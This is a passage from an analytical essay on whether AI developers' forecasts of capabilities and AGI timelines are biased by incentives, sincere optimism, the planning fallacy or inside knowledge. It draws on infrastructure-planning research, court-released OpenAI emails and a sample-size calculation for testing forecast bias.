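Test scores may make people who expect fast progress look more accurate than they are, because a forecaster can predict a score correctly and still be wrong about what the model can do at work. Developers train models to do well on popular tests, whose tasks usually have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, whose tidy problems are unlike research that involves millions of lines of code.

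*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of the tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's tests. The test-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027's original figures were more than 100 times as long as either company's internal figure.

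These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Researchers at OpenAI choose which tasks to give agents, and they may hand over awkward ones or leave out background the agents need. Lifland and Kokotajlo also say that the graph of task lengths first published with AI 2027 contained an error that made progress look too fast. METR's figures were on pace with the corrected curve in February. But even if Naam's ratios are several times too large, much of the ability that AI shows in tests isn't reaching ordinary work.

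Cautious forecasts were the most accurate about the economy as a whole. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that there hasn't been one. Altman had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4. AI 2027's largest numerical error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI. AI Digest's respondents made the same mistake, predicting more than three times as much concern as pollsters found. In both cases, people who were roughly right about the technology expected others to react to it sooner than they did.

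Other economic measures moved faster than outsiders expected. Most LEAP forecasters thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Revenue beat nearly every forecast. Training for tests can't explain the proofs of 2026 either, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Outsiders therefore underestimated what AI could do and how much people would pay for it, but they have so far been right that the rest of the economy would take longer to change.

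## Can incentives be told apart from sincere belief and inside knowledge?

If a chief executive says that AGI is three years away and it takes six, he may have wanted to impress investors, or he may have believed it. The error is three years either way, so even many errors in the predicted direction wouldn't show that incentives caused them.

Incentives, sincere belief and inside knowledge can be told apart only in situations where they would lead to different behavior. Researchers have used such situations to study mortgage bankers and railway planners. AI developers have left some useful documents, and a few natural comparisons are possible, but apparently no one has tested the question systematically.

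### Four explanations for the same error

If incentives bias a developer's forecasts, the forecasts should be bolder when the developer has more to gain. For example, they should be bolder before a share sale than after it, and bolder in public than in private.

Developers may also be sincerely optimistic. People who think AGI is a century away rarely start companies to build it, and investors then choose among those who do. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 would-be founders give honest estimates of the wait for AGI, and that these follow a bell curve with an average of 15 years and a standard deviation of 5 years. If investors fund the 10 who expect AGI soonest, their average estimate will be about 6 years. In this example, money explains why the public mostly hears early dates, but incentives haven't biased any founder's estimate, because each would give the same date with nothing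 to gain.

A third possibility is the planning fallacy, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 term for the tendency to believe that your own project will go to plan even though you know most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the “Planning Fallacy”*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, they predicted 34 days and took 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had called most accurate, and only about half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The 55-day average excludes four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

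The students had no obvious reason to give an interviewer an early date, but they still took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. The late AI products discussed earlier mostly took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as promised, so ordinary optimism about one's own work is large enough to explain those delays.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues removed students' optimistic bias by having them connect their past experience with the new prediction. People who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated how long the work would take. If the planning fallacy explains developers' errors, OpenAI's staff should be too optimistic about OpenAI's next model but not about Google's.

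A developer that has already tested an unreleased model can forecast its abilities better than outsiders can. This inside knowledge explains why developers and outsiders disagree, and why the developers might be right, but it doesn't explain why developers make errors.

| Explanation | Distant forecasts | Forecasts close to release | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Too early | Too cautious, if caution pays | Forecasts change with what the speaker stands to gain |
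| Sincere optimism | Too early | Too early or about right | The speaker says the same in private and after leaving |
| Planning fallacy | Too early | Too early | The speaker is too optimistic about their own projects but not about rivals' |
| Inside knowledge | Little better than outsiders' | Better than outsiders' | The advantage disappears when the model is released |

There is some evidence for inside knowledge. AI Digest's readers forecast 2025 more accurately after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which suggests that OpenAI had useful information that the readers lacked before the announcement. But this knowledge doesn't seem to help developers predict very far ahead. OpenAI said it expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026, and about six months later one of its models disproved a famous conjecture.

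Of the four explanations, only incentives give developers a reason to understate a model's capabilities just before its release. The evidence that they do this is thin. Altman lowered expectations for GPT-4 but raised them for GPT-5, and the typical release date slipped. Excessive optimism about distant capabilities, the other half of the hypothesis, fits three of the explanations equally well.

### Lying and optimism in public works

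Planners of large construction projects also make forecasts that help them raise money, and researchers have argued for decades about whether the planners believe those forecasts. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They concluded that error could not explain the low cost estimates and that lying was the best explanation.

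That conclusion seems too strong. Estimates that are nearly always too low can't result from random mistakes, but sincere optimists also make errors in one direction. Access Magazine (2016) discusses the study and considers deliberate falsifiers less common than people who "earnestly believe they are honest professionals" while promising low costs and high ridership. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors later treated honest and strategic errors as complementary and asked when each is more likely.

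According to the article, honest errors shrink when forecasters get quick, clear feedback on many similar cases, and strategic errors shrink when forecasters gain nothing by misleading people. Weather forecasters have good feedback and no reason to lie, so they show little bias. Small business owners mostly fool themselves. A third of them think they are certain to succeed, although more than 80 percent of such ventures fail. Computer game companies release many games and should know how long the work takes, yet they keep missing the release dates they announce. The article attributes this to strategy, since an early date can stop customers from buying a competitor's game.

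People often fail to learn from their own missed deadlines. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their previous projects later than expected, and students in the researchers' experiments were still too optimistic about when they would finish the next one. This weakens the argument that AI developers' missed release dates are more suspicious than their missed dates for AGI because developers release models often and nobody has built AGI before.

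Comparing rail and road projects tests the effect of incentives more directly. American rail projects typically compete for limited national funding, so their promoters gain from promising low costs and many passengers. Road projects usually receive money from a block grant without competing for it. Cost overruns were about twice as large for rail as for roads, and planners overestimated rail ridership by around 100 percent but showed no such bias for roads. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

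This is good evidence that competition for money biases forecasts. It isn't conclusive, because road projects are also more common and planners have more chances to learn from them. A comparison between AI developers would have the same problem, because they differ in much more than how badly they need money.

### Predictions before a share sale

Richardson and colleagues tested the effect of incentives by checking whether forecasts were easier to beat when a company's insiders were about to sell shares. A similar test for AI, which nobody appears to have run, would compare each developer's predictions in the months before a funding round or share sale with those in the months after.

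OpenAI has raised money so often that many of Altman's statements would fall close to a funding round by chance, so timing alone is weak evidence that fundraising influenced them. For example, nine days before OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion round in October 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If a company is within three months of its next funding round half the time, about half of its boldest predictions should fall in those periods even if they are unrelated to fundraising.

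Funding rounds also tend to follow technical progress, which is an honest reason to predict an earlier date. Predictions from rivals that aren't raising money can help separate the effect of progress from that of fundraising. Suppose a developer moves its expected date for AGI 8 months earlier shortly before a funding round, while these rivals move theirs 5 months earlier. Progress in the field would account for about 5 of the 8 months, and the funding round might explain the other 3.

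In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI delayed its public offering, as Huo (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*. Altman called a listing "ill-advised", while Anthropic pursued one at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. This allows a small comparison, because the two chief executives gave similar warnings although Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and OpenAI had just postponed doing so.

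Amodei's warning is stronger evidence of sincerity than Altman's decision to wait, because Amodei gave it weeks before filing a prospectus. But a warning about very powerful AI also advertises it, so the warning wasn't purely against his interests. Altman could have waited for ordinary financial reasons, since OpenAI's revenue was disappointing that autumn.

### Private words released in court

If developers exaggerate for an audience, their private claims should be more sober than their public ones. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached a jury in April 2026, made public many emails and notes from the company's early years. Nobody seems to have compared them systematically with the same people's public statements at the time.

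The most useful forecasts come from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who led much of its research. In June and July 2017 he sent Musk several predictions, which OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against Musk's claims.

| Private prediction in 2017 | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will "solve" the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 | July 2017 | Beat the world's best players on 11 August 2017 |
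| OpenAI will "completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool an AI) | End of August 2017 | Not solved |
| OpenAI's robot hand will do at least one of three tricks, such as solving a Rubik's cube | December 2017 | Solved a Rubik's cube in October 2019 |
| Robotics "should be completely solved" | July 2020 | Not solved |
| AI should solve a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | 2026, if the unit distance result counts |
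| AI should consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | 2025 at the earliest |

Sutskever also wrote that there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, which he expected to take another two to four years to find. He thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic alone has since committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

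These emails are probably the best evidence that developers mean what they say. Sutskever was as bold in private as his industry is in public, but also admitted that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas". His errors don't look calculated either. Someone managing a donor's expectations would set easy targets for the next month, but Sutskever gave Musk near-term targets that OpenAI missed. The Dota victory took about twice as long as he predicted, and the Rubik's cube more than four times as long. The planning fallacy predicts optimism at every forecast horizon for OpenAI's own projects, and sincere optimism could explain the predictions about AI in general.

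However, Sutskever had a reason to make AGI sound close even in private emails, because Musk was a major donor. In the July email, Musk was asked for many more computer chips and told that the company's plans would need "large amounts of capital". He donated under $45 million to the non-profit, compared with over $90 million from everyone else (Fortune, 2024). Musk had also told Sutskever in 2016 that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months "to show that we are for real", which might explain some of the ambitious short deadlines.

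Other private predictions in the case also suited their writers' interests. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a January 2018 note in which Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and wrote that Tesla could have working full self-driving in about two or three years. That December, Musk put the probability of OpenAI staying relevant to Google without dramatic changes at "0%. Not 1%." By then he had decided to compete with Google through Tesla instead. Both men may have believed what they wrote, but private messages can be as self-interested as public statements.

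The documents also contain the best direct evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought about money and publicity. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement was to attract top talent. In September 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted the notes when she sent the case to trial, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI, in a reply to Musk's filing, objected to how he had quoted them. Willison (2026) reproduces an October 2022 email in which Altman told the board that releasing a small model for home computers would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

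Altman's email makes it more plausible that a developer would time its announcements to discourage rivals, at least small ones that need investors. Analysts' forecasts changed when their incentives changed, and railway planners' forecasts were worst where the planners had to compete for money. It would be surprising if AI executives, who have far more money at stake, were unaffected by incentives. But none of these documents shows anyone changing a predicted date, and Brockman could have wanted a billion dollars and still forecast AGI honestly.

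The best evidence for the influence of incentives would be a public and a private forecast of the same thing, made by the same person at the same time. The closest available pair concerns revenue. Altman hinted publicly that OpenAI might take in $100 billion in 2027, well above the company's reported projection, but the two figures may not have used the same measure.

The court documents are also a biased sample. GeekWire notes that Musk's exhibits are a partial record chosen to support his case, and OpenAI chose the emails it published to support its own. They were disputing whether OpenAI had broken its promise to remain a charity, so neither side was looking for forecasts.

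### Former staff and people without shares

People who leave a developer lose some of their reasons to please it. If their forecasts then become less optimistic, incentives are a likely cause, but if the forecasts stay the same, the optimism was probably sincere. Researchers have to compare the same people's forecasts before and after they leave, because those who leave differ from those who stay. Some resign because progress has disappointed them and others because it has frightened them.

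Daniel Kokotajlo is the most useful single case. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to lose him his shares. He then co-wrote AI 2027, a forecast about as bold as any an OpenAI shareholder might publish, so his optimism about capabilities didn't depend on the shares. It could still have depended on other rewards, such as the attention a striking forecast brings.

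*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reports on a June 2024 letter in which a group of current and former employees accused their companies of secrecy. Their complaint fits the idea that developers know more than they say, but it was about dangers, not dated forecasts, so nobody can score it for accuracy.

Altman offered a similar test of his own beliefs. In August 2018 he wrote to Musk that he didn't plan to take any equity in OpenAI, but that if the company were building something valuable that wasn't AGI, "then maybe I'd want equity". By that account, asking for shares would have been a sign that he had stopped expecting AGI. In October 2022 he told Musk that he still had none. But a chief executive without shares can have other reasons to want investment. Running the leading AI developer brings power and fame, and Altman's job depended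 on raising billions of dollars.

No published study seems to compare the forecasts of employees with and without shares, or of the same employees before and after they leave. Researchers could make both comparisons fairly cheaply by asking developers' staff each year for anonymous forecasts and how much of their wealth is in company shares, and continuing to survey them after they resign.

### Companies with different finances

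Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI depends on outside investors. If incentives matter, OpenAI's leaders should predict earlier dates than Google's.

In June 2026 Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and the heads of some rival companies expected it sooner (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). This is slight evidence against incentives as the explanation for short forecasts, because few companies needed money more than OpenAI did, yet Altman's forecast was not the earliest. But most of its rivals were raising money too, and the executives may have meant different things by human intelligence.

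Hassabis, at Google DeepMind, has tended to give later dates than Amodei at Anthropic, which fits incentives better than sincere belief or inside knowledge. But Hassabis also sets a higher standard, an AI that could invent a theory like Einstein's. His colleague Legg has the same financial backing and gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028.

Legg's forecast is more informative than the comparison between companies. In 2011 he was a founder of a start-up that needed investors. Google bought the company in 2014, which removed that need, and he was still giving the same date in 2025. This is close to an ideal test, because the same person forecast the same event before and after a large change in finances, and the result suggests that he was sincere. But it is only one case, and by 2025 he had a reputation for consistency to protect.

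Nobody has made this comparison across many developers. It would need forecasts of the same event and a way to account for how close each company really was to achieving it.

### Houses, chips and other costly commitments

Another way to find out what people believe is to look at what they do with their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether bankers who packaged and traded mortgages had known that American house prices were about to crash. They took mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and looked up their homes in public records. They compared the managers with stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

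The mortgage bankers bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones during the boom, and their homes performed significantly worse than those of the other groups. If they had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes or at least avoided buying more. Most of them therefore seem to have believed in the market, whatever their bonuses encouraged them to say at work. Cheng and colleagues could not see the bankers' other investments, so some may have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show.

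A version for AI would look at choices by developers' staff that make sense only if AGI is close, such as saving nothing for retirement. Selling company shares would be harder to interpret, because an employee with nearly all her wealth in one company has good reason to sell some even if she expects AGI next year. Nobody appears to have done such a study.

Most discussion instead concerns companies' own commitments, especially their enormous contracts for computing power. Musk said in 2015, when he was deciding how much time to give OpenAI, that "action should follow belief". By that principle, a developer that orders hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power presumably expects demand for it.

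But a large commitment can be rational for a company with modest expectations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $100 billion of computing will earn $250 billion if demand for AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. A company that has to pay the whole bill itself should place the order only if it thinks the chance of that demand is above 40 percent. If lenders and suppliers would bear all but $20 billion of the loss, the company would gain $150 billion or lose $20 billion, so the order is worthwhile at any chance above about 12 percent. The order is therefore evidence of a minimum level of confidence, which falls as others take on more of the risk.

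Microsoft, for example, committed $13 billion to OpenAI and projected a return of $92 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* If the only other outcome had been to lose everything, a 14 percent chance of success would have been enough for Microsoft to break even on average. Nadella also feared that Microsoft would fade as IBM had while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, which was a reason to invest at even worse odds.

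Microsoft's private emails show that it could support OpenAI without believing that AGI was close. In 2018 one of its executives, Harry Shum, wrote that when he visited OpenAI about a year earlier, he could not see "any immediate breakthrough in AGI". His colleague Jason Zander worried that OpenAI would take its business to Amazon. Sherwood News, which published the exchange, reports that Microsoft kept supporting OpenAI partly to prevent this. An outsider who knew only about the support would have overestimated how impressed Microsoft was.

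Computing contracts are also evidence of the demand developers expect, rather than of whether they expect AGI. A developer that expects to sell many coding agents needs the same chips as one that expects to build a superintelligence. The contracts make it hard to believe that developers privately think AI is a fad, but they are little help in judging whether a chief executive who predicts AGI in 2028 really expects it in 2032.

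### How many statements would a test need?

Even without asking about causes, a reliable test of horizon bias needs more data than anyone has collected. Suppose 70 percent of developers' distant predictions are really too optimistic, compared with 40 percent of their near-term ones. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's power), and a 5 percent chance of reporting one if it doesn't. The number of statements needed in each group is

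n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6))² / (0.7 − 0.4)² ≈ 42

Here 0.55 is the average of the two proportions, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power. The test needs 84 resolved statements, 42 in each group. If the true difference were half as large, say 60 percent against 45 percent, it would need 173 in each group. The earlier table lists fifteen developer predictions about capabilities, and only one of the five distant ones has a result.

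The formula also assumes that the statements are independent, which developers' statements aren't. If a chief executive is too optimistic in one interview, he will probably be too optimistic in the next. When each of several speakers contributes *m* statements, the equivalent number of independent statements is roughly

total statements / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two statements by the same speaker. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the second always repeats the first.

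Six executives who make seven distant predictions each would provide the required 42. But if ρ is 0.6 (a guess), those 42 count as only about 9 independent statements (42 / 4.6). With 9 in each group, the test would miss a real difference about three times out of four. More interviews with the same six people would hardly help, because their predictions can never count as more than 10 independent statements (6 / 0.6). Reaching 42 independent statements would take at least 26 speakers.

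A researcher can recover some of this loss by comparing each executive's distant predictions with the same executive's near ones, because a general tendency to optimism then largely cancels out. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of shared luck, since one unexpected boom or slowdown would affect all the predictions that came due during it.

Testing incentives takes even more data, because the researcher has to find out whether horizon bias is larger for speakers with more to gain. Suppose those speakers are too optimistic in 70 percent of their distant predictions and 40 percent of their near ones, while speakers with little to gain are too optimistic in 40 percent of both. By a similar calculation, the researcher would need about 82 independent statements in each of the four groups, or nearly 330 in total. There may not be enough chief executives of frontier AI companies to supply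 them, but a survey of developers' employees could, since they number in the thousands.
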